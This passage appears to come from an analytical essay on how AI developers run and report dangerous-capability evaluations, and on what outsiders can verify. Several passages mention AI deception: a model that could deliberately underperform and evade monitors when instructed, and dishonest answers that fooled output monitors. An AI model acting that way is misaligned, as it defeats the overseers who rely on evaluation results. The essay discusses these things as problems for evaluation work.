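| Cell culture | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA quantification | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

Every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. The interval for the core sequence ranges from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6.

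After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit is the same as for the core sequence by coincidence. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked.

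The trial was inconclusive because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They conclude that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase completion of complex procedures but brought a modest benefit. The data are evidence against a very large uplift for novices like these. It is unclear whether they rule out the "meaningful" uplift in OpenAI's "High" threshold, because OpenAI hasn't set a number for it.

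Hong and colleagues published their analysis code, but repeating the trial would be expensive. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of more than 22,000 hours. Paying them an assumed wage of $20 an hour would cost about $450,000, before laboratory space, materials and staff. A repeat of the same size would probably be inconclusive again. A trial would need about 350 people per group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent, based on the same kind of calculation that Hong and colleagues used to arrive at 75. Paying 700 participants would cost about $2 million.

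New models also come out faster than trials can be finished. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were released while this trial was running, and participants received them partway through. By the time the results appeared, in February 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. A team that repeated the trial with the 2025 models, if they were still available, would learn little about current risk. If it used current models, it would be running a new experiment, and a different result wouldn't show that Hong and colleagues were wrong. The team could still use the internet group's results to decide what success rate to plan for.

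### From an interval to a decision

The same score can lead to different decisions under different rules for handling uncertainty. With the threshold again at 50 per cent and 100 independent tasks, a model that solves 49 passes if the developer simply compares the score with the threshold. If the developer must show with one-sided 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 50 per cent, the model passes only if it solves 41 or fewer. If regulators must show with the same confidence that the rate is above 50 per cent, a model that solves 58 still passes.

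Putting the burden of proof on the developer errs on the side of caution and gives the developer a reason to run larger tests. With only 20 tasks, it could clear a model only if the model solved at most 5. If the burden lay with regulators, a model could solve 14 of the 20 and still pass, so small tests would favour the developer.

Guidance on statistics has improved in 2026. In January, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft practices, including some for analysing and reporting results. In July, the International Network published a guide that recommends running several trials per task, calculating how many tasks a test needs, and reporting results with error bars. The guide also describes preregistration as best practice, in which testers write and approve their experiments and a draft of the report before they start work with the model.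 But it excludes uplift studies and the interpretation of results, so it gives developers no rule for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Researchers can still make sensible changes to a preregistered plan. Hong and colleagues replaced their planned significance test because too few participants succeeded for it to work properly. They also lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended, but before they knew which participants had used models. Readers can judge these changes because the team registered its original plan and disclosed what it changed.

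A developer could handle a threshold decision in the same way. It would publish the decision rule, the date it was set, any later changes, the number of tasks and runs, the interval, and how its calculation allowed for related tasks. It would also disclose any runs it added after seeing early results, since a developer that keeps testing until the score falls below the threshold can clear a dangerous model by luck. For the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, the published statistics would be 6 completions in 10 runs on one simulated network, with a 95 per cent interval of 31 to 83 per cent.

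## What developers' reports disclose

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist of 28 criteria for what developers' model reports should include about chemical and biological tests. Several of the researchers work at METR, SecureBio or GovAI, and they revised their drafts after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It doesn't fully cover uplift trials or red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous help from a model.

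| Group | Criteria | What the model report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability each test measures and the kind of attacker it concerns; what a score can show; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions; who wrote the answer key; who or what marked the answers, and how far the markers agreed |
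| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested; the safeguards active during the test; the prompts, tools and limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores; the margin of uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the test, or why there is no such comparison and what replaces it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what would have changed it; expected progress; how long staff had to weigh the results; any disagreements |

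Some criteria apply only to certain tests. Three apply only when people mark the answers and three others only when an AI model does, and the baseline criteria are split in a similar way. A test that people mark and that the developer compares with human experts has to meet 23 criteria.

On each criterion, a model report earns half a point if it contains the required minimum, and a full point if it also contains all or most of the further details listed. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report too thin for independent scrutiny if it falls short of full credit on any criterion.

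One criterion concerns what a score can show. Suppose a developer's model scores 55 per cent on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The developer gets no points for publishing only the score, and half a point if it adds that a low score is strong evidence against expert-level skill. For the full point, it must also state the cut-off, justify it, and say whether its staff chose it before or after the test. In McCaslin and colleagues' example answer, the cut-off is 60 per cent, the score of novices with an undergraduate education in science. The test is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below the novices almost certainly lacks that ability. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it, and the developer would need to test further.

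A developer that chose the cut-off after seeing the score would still earn the full point, as long as it admitted this.

### Good reporting and rerunnable tests

STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it well enough for readers to see its flaws. The scorer also looks at only one document, so a developer loses points for leaving out expert scores even if they are published in the benchmark's original paper.

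Full marks for a model report don't guarantee that an outsider can rerun the test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a very detailed report may not allow replication, because the developer may have used a private version of the model, a private harness or private questions.

A developer could meet every STREAM criterion when reporting a test that readers can't run. For example, it might write 200 virology questions, keep them secret, and run them on a version of its model trained to refuse less. A reader could judge whether 200 questions are enough, whether the markers were qualified and whether the cut-off makes sense, but she couldn't run the test because she would have neither the questions nor the model. Another developer might report only that its open-weight model scored 71 per cent on a public benchmark. This is poor reporting, but she could download the model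 and the benchmark and get her own score the same day. If she got 64 per cent, though, she wouldn't know why the scores differed.

### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had published all three reports before STREAM existed. Two researchers scored most of the tests separately, though only one scored Gemini's at first. The whole team then settled disagreements, by majority vote where necessary, and sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, so this wasn't an independent trial of the standard.

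The reports were compared on 23 criteria. On eight of these, at least one report earned full credit for at least one test. On another eight, the best score was half credit, and on the remaining seven, no report earned any credit. These are the best scores across all tests, and most individual tests scored much lower. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

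All three companies used a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks models to find the problem in a laboratory protocol. They left out different things:

| Information | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled confidence intervals for the VCT | No | No | Yes |
| Human experts' scores on the VCT | Yes | Yes | No |
| A sample question from any test | No | No | No |
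| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |
| Specific results that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |

The first two gaps look easy to close, since each company could copy what a competitor already publishes. The last three are more serious. Without the elicitation details, a reader can't rule out that a low score reflects only weak prompting. And if the developer never said what result would change its conclusion, a reader can't tell whether any result would have. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, but it didn't explain how many thresholds, or which combination of them, a model would have to pass before the company changed its conclusion.

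Missing details can change what readers conclude from a report. OpenAI tested o3 on a version of the VCT in which only one option is correct, and o3 scored 59 per cent, the same as the older o1. A reader would reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better at virology troubleshooting. SecureBio later ran both models on its recommended version, which requires the model to pick every correct option and no others, and o3 scored 44 per cent to o1's 35. Scores on the easier version may have hit a ceiling. I wouldn't call this concealment, because OpenAI had disclosed the format and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended one. But OpenAI didn't explain how the format might affect the result, although it did explain this when it changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open questions.

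In the Gemini report, Google DeepMind compared the new model only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it was somewhat better but not whether it was good. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (On the virology test the experts had taken the harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

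Anthropic's report on Claude 4 includes an evaluation with a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. It gives no sample question, so readers can't tell whether the answers are textbook facts or workable plans, and therefore how worrying a high score would be.

Reed and colleagues picked three of the most detailed reports of the time, so other companies' reports were probably worse. They also had the impression that reporting was improving. They asked others to repeat the comparison on newer models, but there appears to be no published STREAM scoring of a 2026 report.

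### Broader surveys

STREAM barely addresses who ran a test and on what terms. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examines this in 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers. It scores each report from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on nine components. Three general components cover the justification for the methods, their assumptions and their limitations. The other six cover who the testers were, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work.

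The average score was 0.86. Reports did best on limitations (1.30) and on what the testers had examined (1.25). They did worst on access and resources (0.35) and on the choice and payment of testers (0.15). Only seven of the 20 reports gave any information about access and resources, and only three gave any about choice and payment. None covered either topic comprehensively. These gaps matter because, if testers don't mention the conditions they worked under, a two-day test of a heavily guarded model looks as reliable as a two-month test of an unguarded one.

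The quality of reporting also varied within companies. The average scores of Google's four documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, and 1.44 was the highest in the survey. Mistral's report and DeepSeek's report on R1 had the lowest, 0.22. As with STREAM, these scores measure disclosure, so a team that disclosed that it had no outside review, and justified this, could earn a 2 for review.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger survey of whether public results come with the settings needed to rerun them. It covers about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks of all kinds. Its "reproducibility signal" flags a result if the record lacks the temperature or the limit on output length. For tests of agents, the record must also include the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

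Of the database's 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one required setting. The output limit was missing from 95.6 per cent and the temperature from 93.9 per cent. No test of an agent had a recorded plan or limits. The database held results from both the developer and an outside party for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, the outside parties' records contained 16.6 per cent of the basic settings, while the developers' contained none.

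Some of this gap may come from the way the database collects results. It draws partly on leaderboards and converted test logs, and a developer may have stated the temperature somewhere that the software doesn't read. On the project's website, the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, 78 per cent of 134,652 score records have at least one set-up item undisclosed, down from 96.5 per cent. Reporting could have improved, or the project could have added better-documented results or changed its list of items.

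The signal is best understood as a count of missing basic information, so a result that passes it isn't necessarily reproducible. The signal doesn't cover hardware, the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), or whether an outsider can get the model or the questions. A result that fails the signal might still be easy to rerun from public code.

Few people seem to be checking results. In the same database, 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Scores differed by more than 5 per cent in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure. Reuel and colleagues apply this cut-off without allowing for chance, so some differences on small benchmarks may be noise.

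### Tracing claims in a 2026 report

The surveys count missing items but don't trace claims to their evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good report to check this way because OpenAI used it to justify releasing its first model at the Critical level.

Readers first need to note which version of the card they are using. OpenAI published it on 3 September and had revised it on three dates by the end of the month. It removed a chart it thought confusing and later, on 22 September, corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had misconfigured the original test. OpenAI lists these changes at the top of the card, which is good practice. It also warns that scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, and that scores in previous system cards generally aren't comparable with the new ones. Looking for a trend across several years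 of OpenAI's reports could therefore mislead a reader.

The main cyber claim is that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person ...". This paraphrases the first of two routes to OpenAI's Critical threshold, either of which is enough on its own. (The second is a novel attack from start to finish.) OpenAI's definition of the first route is stricter than the paraphrase. It requires exploits of all severity levels in systems that are critical as well as hardened, with no human intervention. An attack in which a person stepped in twice over a week could fit the paraphrase but not the definition. OpenAI may have wanted plain language for general readers, but anyone checking the claim has to decide which version to test.

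Outside evidence supports part of the developer's report. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* presents the results of tests by Irregular, a security company. The average success rate on the company's CyScenarioBench rose from 27 to 59 per cent. Astra also solved 20 of the 22 challenges in Irregular's Atomic suite at least once, though readers would need the number of attempts to know how reliably it can solve them.

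Irregular's FrontierCyber comes closest to testing the first route. It uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws and did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges. However, most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the top level. How far these results show that Astra can exploit "many" hardened critical systems depends on how Irregular's difficulty levels correspond to OpenAI's definition.

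Ordinary users can't settle this by repeating the tests, because OpenAI has blocked exploit creation in the released model for now, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The article also reports that Astra scored 42.4 per cent on another test, ExploitGym. OpenAI plans to give trusted users in its Daybreak programme access to more complex work, so they may be able to attempt a replication before anyone else.

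The card also contains a claim about biological safeguards, that Astra reliably refuses to help when an attacker uses jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks on biological, violent and cyber topics, written by other AI models that had been instructed to break past GPT models. It then measured Astra's refusal rates, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, and found them to be high.

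OpenAI describes this test fairly well. It discloses that it switched off the other safeguards it uses in production, so that the result would reflect the model alone. It also says that half the prompts came from an attacker model it had not used to produce training data. This makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise one attacker's style. OpenAI also warns that the comparison with older models is uneven because the attackers had tailored their prompts to those models. But an outsider would need the prompts to repeat the test, and can't reproduce its conditions on the public product, where classifiers may block a prompt that the model itself would have answered.

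Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 is more useful for a claim about biological capability. Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons (its CB-1 level) but not novel ones (CB-2). It also judges that Opus 5 poses no more risk in this area than its earlier model, Mythos 5. Checking that comparison requires both models' results on the same tests with equally strong elicitation. A reader also needs the evidence about Mythos 5, which is in a second system card, because if Anthropic was wrong about that model, showing that Opus 5 is no more dangerous won't correct the mistake.

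SecureBio, an outside organisation, ran biological tests on two pre-release checkpoints. It identifies which checkpoint it used and the model's reasoning setting, and describes its four question-and-answer benchmarks, which range from general biology to practical troubleshooting of agents that could become weapons. SecureBio concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern, and readers can weigh that judgement against the scores. But a label such as "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2" doesn't help anyone obtain the model to rerun the tests.

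| Claim | What an outsider could rerun | What she could only inspect | What she must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws | Individual exploits, if she has their details and the affected software | Irregular's published results | How much effort and help each success took, where the testers haven't published a full record |
| Astra's ability extends to many hardened critical systems | Nothing without the tasks and a version of Astra that will write exploits | OpenAI's definition and its summary of the evidence | OpenAI's judgement that the evidence meets the definition |
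| Astra refuses biological jailbreaks | New jailbreaks on the public product, with all its safeguards active | OpenAI's description of the prompts and its refusal rates | That the prompts are as good as a determined attacker's |
| Opus 5 lacks CB-2 ability | Public benchmarks on the released model, as far as its safeguards allow | Anthropic's scores and reasoning | That elicitation was strong enough, and that the judgement about Mythos 5 was right |

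The last claim depends most on trust because it's a claim that an ability is absent. OpenAI's card also reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught when testers gave it adversarial instructions to evade its monitors. OpenAI doesn't claim that Astra does this unprompted. Still, readers of a low score need to know how the developer ruled out deliberate underperformance, and a list of prompts and token limits doesn't show this.

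### Why developers leave things out

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published by the developers' association, the Frontier Model Forum, divides information about biological tests into three tiers according to who should see it. The public tier includes the method of analysis, the main findings, results on public benchmarks and the study's limitations. Fully specified threat models, in-depth evaluation methods and detailed interpretation of results go only to trusted networks. Specific weaknesses of a model, training data and private datasets stay private. The scheme restricts some details because they could help an attacker or draw attention to a promising route.

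The Forum's scheme conflicts with STREAM in places. To earn full credit for elicitation under STREAM, a developer must describe its methods in great detail, with example prompts if possible. The Forum advises sharing in-depth methods only within trusted networks. A company that followed this advice would tend to leave out some of the details that Reed and colleagues found missing from all three reports.

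The Forum also notes that the right tier for many items, including the main findings, may depend on the results. This makes sense for security, because a description of a failed attack is less useful to a criminal than a description of a successful one. But if companies publish reassuring results in full and worrying ones in outline, readers will tend to get a biased picture, with the most detail about tests that found little cause for concern.

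Reed and colleagues suggest other possible reasons. Developers may worry that published questions will end up in training data, or that their elicitation methods are commercially valuable. They may also prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole, which makes it hard to say in advance what would change their minds. Some of these reasons are better than others. One sample question with the pathogen's name redacted reveals very little, and OpenAI published such examples in 2024. A company can also publish examples of results that would worry it without committing to act on them.

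Lack of time is a weaker excuse for omitting details. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that companies write model reports on tight commercial schedules, but when drafting their own sample answers, they found that many criteria took only a few sentences to address. A developer's staff already know how many questions a test has and how many times they ran it.

Under STREAM, a developer can withhold details that are too sensitive to publish and keep the points for them if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then makes a statement about them in the model report. The public still can't examine the test, so readers have to decide how far to trust that body.

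## Secret tests and outside evaluators

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the public can reasonably trust an independent body that has examined a developer's secret tests, and that a claim nobody outside the developer can check should carry less weight. They want NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, to apply this rule to the papers it publishes, but the reasoning fits a model report equally well. Reduced to its steps, it runs:

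1. A claim that justifies releasing a model must be open to correction.
2. Independent checking is how people find the errors in such claims.
3. Where publication would be dangerous, confidential checking can replace public checking.
4. A developer that allows neither must make a narrower claim.

The rule applies to conclusions, such as "the model is below the threshold for dangerous cyber ability" in the invented hacking example. That is a safety claim because a company could release a model based on it. The rule does not apply to descriptions of scores, such as "the model solved 40 of 100 tasks."

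### Why tests stay secret

Vishwarupe and colleagues think the field expects more openness for low-stakes results than for high-stakes ones. Researchers who publish an image-recognition result usually release their code and test set, while a claim that a model poses little risk to society often comes with no traceable method. This ranking is their own judgement, informed by published transparency scores. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, whose disclosure they regard as the most cooperative anyone can currently observe. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and AISI ran its own tests, but Anthropic redacted key sections of the assessment and outsiders can't repeat the company's tests.

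Some tests, however, are too dangerous to publish. Prompts that reliably get weapons advice out of a model would help a criminal, and so would the transcripts. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that correcting errors requires a qualified outsider, who can work in confidence. Medical ethics boards read patients' records, cleared scientists review classified research, and security teams examine software flaws before anyone publishes them.

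The software comparison fits least well because a company can patch a flaw and then disclose it, while a method for making a pathogen stays dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum suggests sharing a specific model weakness more widely once the developer has patched it, or after a set period such as 12 months. That could work for a jailbreak but not for a test's answer key that contains hazardous biology.

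Testers also hide harmless questions to prevent contamination, and they may need to hide them even from the developer. SecureBio runs private tests for AI companies without giving them the solutions, and reports only summary statistics so that a company can't train its model for particular tasks. It also keeps a holdout set that it shares with nobody. If a model does much better on the other tests than on the holdout set, its training data may have included those tests.

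This protects the test but makes it harder to check. Nobody outside SecureBio can check the holdout tasks for faults like the misnamed file in Intercode, and a summary score doesn't show which tasks the model failed.

### Errors that a rerun repeats

Outsiders do find errors, as the US, UK and Singaporean institutes did when they compared the logs of their maths test. Vishwarupe and colleagues go further and treat reproducibility as the standard way to detect and correct distorted measurements, but some of the evidence they cite doesn't support that. In one study, models gave dishonest answers that fooled every output monitor the researchers tried, so rerunning the test would only reproduce the wrong score.

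A better defence of the second step is that an outsider who can see the materials may notice that the test is invalid. Vishwarupe and colleagues would help her by requiring every claim to come with a scope statement that names the model version, the test environment, the parts of the pipeline that were present, and the known uncertainties, such as whether the model recognised the test. If the testers report using single prompts and no tools, she knows that the claim doesn't cover a model working as an agent, even if every number is right. The statement would still leave out any weaknesses the researchers don't know about.

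### Can a panel stand in for the public?

Under the proposal, a panel of five to seven people would read sensitive material in a secure environment run by a host such as a national AI institute. The host would log their access and forbid local copies. The panel would then publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence supports the claim.

Few people are qualified to be reviewers, and many of them have ties to the companies. Reviewers would therefore serve fixed three-year terms. They would step aside if, for example, they had written a paper with the researchers in the past five years, received funding from the company in the past two, or had immediate family working there. These rules cover only past and current ties, so they wouldn't exclude a reviewer who hopes to work for the company next year.

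The rules are also inconsistent. The main text restricts the panel to unaffiliated academics and staff of government institutes, but an appendix also allows evaluators such as METR, provided that no single developer supplies most of their funding. An evaluator that got 40 per cent of its money from each of two developers would qualify, though its staff would have to step aside when either company submitted a paper. Under the appendix, the panel also won't know whose model it is reviewing, which seems unrealistic if the package includes access to the model.

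Time is a bigger limit. Vishwarupe and colleagues budget 40 to 60 hours per paper for the whole panel, or roughly 6 to 12 hours per member, and propose starting with at most five papers per conference cycle. In 12 hours a reviewer can read the argument for the threshold and sample the transcripts, but she can't rerun a long hacking evaluation. The panel also looks at the confidential evidence only once or twice, whereas anyone can examine public evidence for years, so confidential checking replaces only part of what public checking does.

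A panel may also be too slow to inform a release decision. It could still correct a claim afterwards, and the developer could then restrict the model, unless it had already published the weights.

### Matching the claim to the checking

The proposal's three tiers connect the amount of checking to the strength of the claim.

| Tier | When it applies | What the developer provides | What the claim can support |
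|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no material risk | Prompts, code, marking rules, data or substitutes for them, the model version, and instructions for a rerun | An ordinary empirical conclusion |
| Controlled | Publication is risky, but confidential review is feasible | The materials, to a panel or approved auditors; a summary and the reasons for redactions, to the public | A strong but qualified conclusion |
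| Restricted | Even confidential review isn't feasible | The claim and the reasons for withholding the evidence | Context only, and no conclusion about a threshold or a release |

If the developer in the hacking example published its tasks and code, it could say that its model was below the threshold. If only a panel had seen them, it could say the same with the panel's caveats. If no outsider had seen them, it could report that the model solved 40 of 100 tasks in internal tests, but not draw a conclusion about the threshold. Reviewers could challenge the choice of tier, and the panel could decide that supposedly sensitive material was safe to publish.

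Companies might respond by avoiding the conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues think that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, and that readers can learn something about a claim when a company doesn't allow even confidential review. But OpenAI and Anthropic justify their releases in their own model reports, which no conference reviews, so NeurIPS has little influence over their release decisions. A regulator or a company's board could adopt the same rule. A tight schedule isn't a good excuse for ignoring the rule, since a narrower claim takes no longer to write.

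The restricted tier is flawed because it also excludes claims that a model has crossed a threshold. When OpenAI said in August that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, outsiders had little way to check this. Discounting the warning for that reason would have been a mistake, because a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. The rule would work better if it applied only to reassuring claims.

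Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate controlled review with an invented model, Frontier-7B. Its developer claims that the model stays below a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks on 2,400 secret prompts. The panel receives the prompts, the AI judge's instructions, the score on each prompt, the reasons for the threshold and access to the checkpoint. It finds the claim adequately supported within its stated scope, with three caveats:

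- On a sample of 200 prompts, the AI judge disagreed with the human majority about 8 per cent of the time, and the developer didn't allow for this when it compared the score with the threshold.
- The testers gave the model no agent tools.
- Nobody tested whether the model's behaviour depended on recognising the evaluation.

The panel seems too generous. If the judge found dangerous help in 3 per cent of the answers and the threshold was 5 per cent, an error rate of 8 per cent could easily hide a result above the threshold. The developer is also claiming that an ability is absent after using weak elicitation. A reader who saw only the proposed label, "Confidentially Reviewed", would not know about either problem, so the caveats need to appear wherever the claim does.

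### Who may see the evidence

The Frontier Model Forum sorts information into three tiers by who may see it, not by how strong a claim it supports. The middle tier is for trusted networks, which can include government agencies, researchers, other developers and key suppliers.

Under the Forum's scheme, a company can publish an unqualified finding that its model is low-risk while sharing the detailed methods only within a trusted network. Vishwarupe and colleagues would accept the finding as a qualified conclusion only if independent reviewers had examined the evidence and reported on it. Sharing the methods with trusted people doesn't meet this condition, because none of them has to read the methods closely or tell the public what they think.

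The two schemes differ least on claims that a model lacks an ability. The Forum reports that some experts want more transparency for such claims, partly because evidence of a missing ability is less hazardous and partly because outsiders need the detail to assess it. Many experts also want developers to publish their elicitation methods, but the Forum found too little agreement to recommend this. It suggests that companies might instead publish how many hours they spent on elicitation.

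### What outside evaluators can check

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) expects third-party assessments to confirm a developer's claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise. These aims require different kinds of work.

| What the outsider does | What this can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the developer's test | Wrong settings, marking errors and chance variation | Whether the test measures the right thing |
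| Runs a different test | Whether the conclusion holds on other tasks | Why the two results differ, if they do |
| Reads the developer's results | Gaps between the evidence and the conclusion | Anything missing from the records |

SecureBio and Irregular ran different tests on Astra from the developer's, as AISI did on Mythos Preview. Running different tests is often the best way to find out whether a model is dangerous, but it could leave a marking error in OpenAI's own tests undetected. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organisation's own model evaluations separately from its reviews of developers' risk assessments. The phrase "independently evaluated" does not distinguish between the two.

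An evaluator may get less than any of these. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that METR once had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. Each includes everything in the level before it.

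| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, including the model's reasoning; several checkpoints; a version without refusal training; safety filters on or off | The system prompt, the model's tools, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, details of the safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's data; control of sampling; the probability of each token; the safety filters' responses | Detailed descriptions of internal test methods; sampling settings | At least 20 business days |
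| AL3 | The model's internal computations; custom training methods; direct access to the safety filters | Full internal reports and transcripts; the make-up of the training data; the design of the agent software | More than 20 business days |

Deeper access to a model helps most in checking claims that it lacks an ability. Further training can bring out abilities that prompting does not, and token probabilities give a more precise estimate from fewer runs. Access to internal computations may reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried using such access with a closed model.

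The levels fit a rerun poorly because they combine access to the model with information about the developer's tests, and a rerun needs more of the second. AL1's access to the model is enough for an outsider to repeat the developer's test, but she also needs the tasks and the harness, and full transcripts and agent designs appear only at AL3. A company could offer AL1 access with AL3 information, since Charnock and colleagues say that it needn't provide the same level of everything.

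Evaluators often get less time than the 20 business days in AL1, a figure that comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. UK AISI and Apollo, a research organisation that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio had less than a week with Astra. With so little time, evaluators mostly have to reuse existing tests and can't repeat the ones that go wrong. A longer period also has a drawback, because the developer may change the model before release. Charnock and colleagues worked from public documents, so they may have underestimated the access some evaluators had.

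### The evaluators' own standards

AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. It sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including access "sufficient" for the property under test, but does not specify what access is sufficient in each case. SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has published how it applies the standard.

SecureBio asks developers for a version of the model close to the one the public will get and another without filters or refusal training. It reports which versions it received, for how long, and whether this access was enough. It also controls the methods, the analysis and the text of its public report. The developer sees the report before publication and can mark confidential business information for removal, but it can't remove an unfavourable result. If SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially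 affects the conclusions. Some companies cover its costs, which it discloses, but it accepts no payment that depends on the findings.

These practices give readers much of the information that developers should report under STREAM. Others still can't rerun SecureBio's tests, because many of the tasks are private. SecureBio also judges for itself whether its access was sufficient.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes METR's Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared unpublished information and let METR publish without their approval. But METR's report omits some supporting context without marking each omission. Some agreements could also contain an exit clause that lets the developer block adverse findings, so the public learns only that a review took place. If companies used such clauses often, the published reviews would look more reassuring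 than the full set.

### What companies do with the findings

An accurate outside evaluation makes little difference if the developer ignores it. In November 2026, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The study identified 1,120 findings and classified 211 as adverse results about a named model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met its criteria for significant risk.

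For 154 of the 179 findings (86 per cent), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of these cases involved binding action.

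The figure of 86 per cent shows that outsiders usually can't tell whether a finding changed anything, though companies may have acted on those findings. A developer may fix a weakness quietly, because describing the fix could help attackers or embarrass the company. The study could also miss problems that an evaluator reported in confidence and the company fixed before anyone published them. This also makes replication harder, because if a second team repeats the test and doesn't find the weakness, it can't tell whether the company fixed it or the first team was wrong.

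*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the company document what it did about each finding and why, and that the evaluator then retest the model and look for new faults caused by the fix. The company and an oversight body would receive the full results. Such retesting requires the evaluator to keep its access after the release.

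### Who pays the evaluators

Most evaluations in model reports aren't independent. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that developers had run 68 per cent of them internally. Some of the outside evaluators received money from developers whose models they helped assess. *FLARE-AI* (2026) calls contracted work "second-party" evaluation and reserves "third-party" for evaluators independent of the developer. By that definition, much of what companies describe as third-party testing is second-party.

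*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes several ways money can affect evaluators' judgement. A small evaluator may depend on one company's contracts, its staff may still own shares from an earlier job at an AI company, and they may hope to work for a company they are assessing. The paper compares these conflicts of interest with Arthur Andersen's. The accounting firm earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud.

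In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, set out conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under these conditions, no frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. The signatories also ask companies to use several evaluators and let them say where they disagree.

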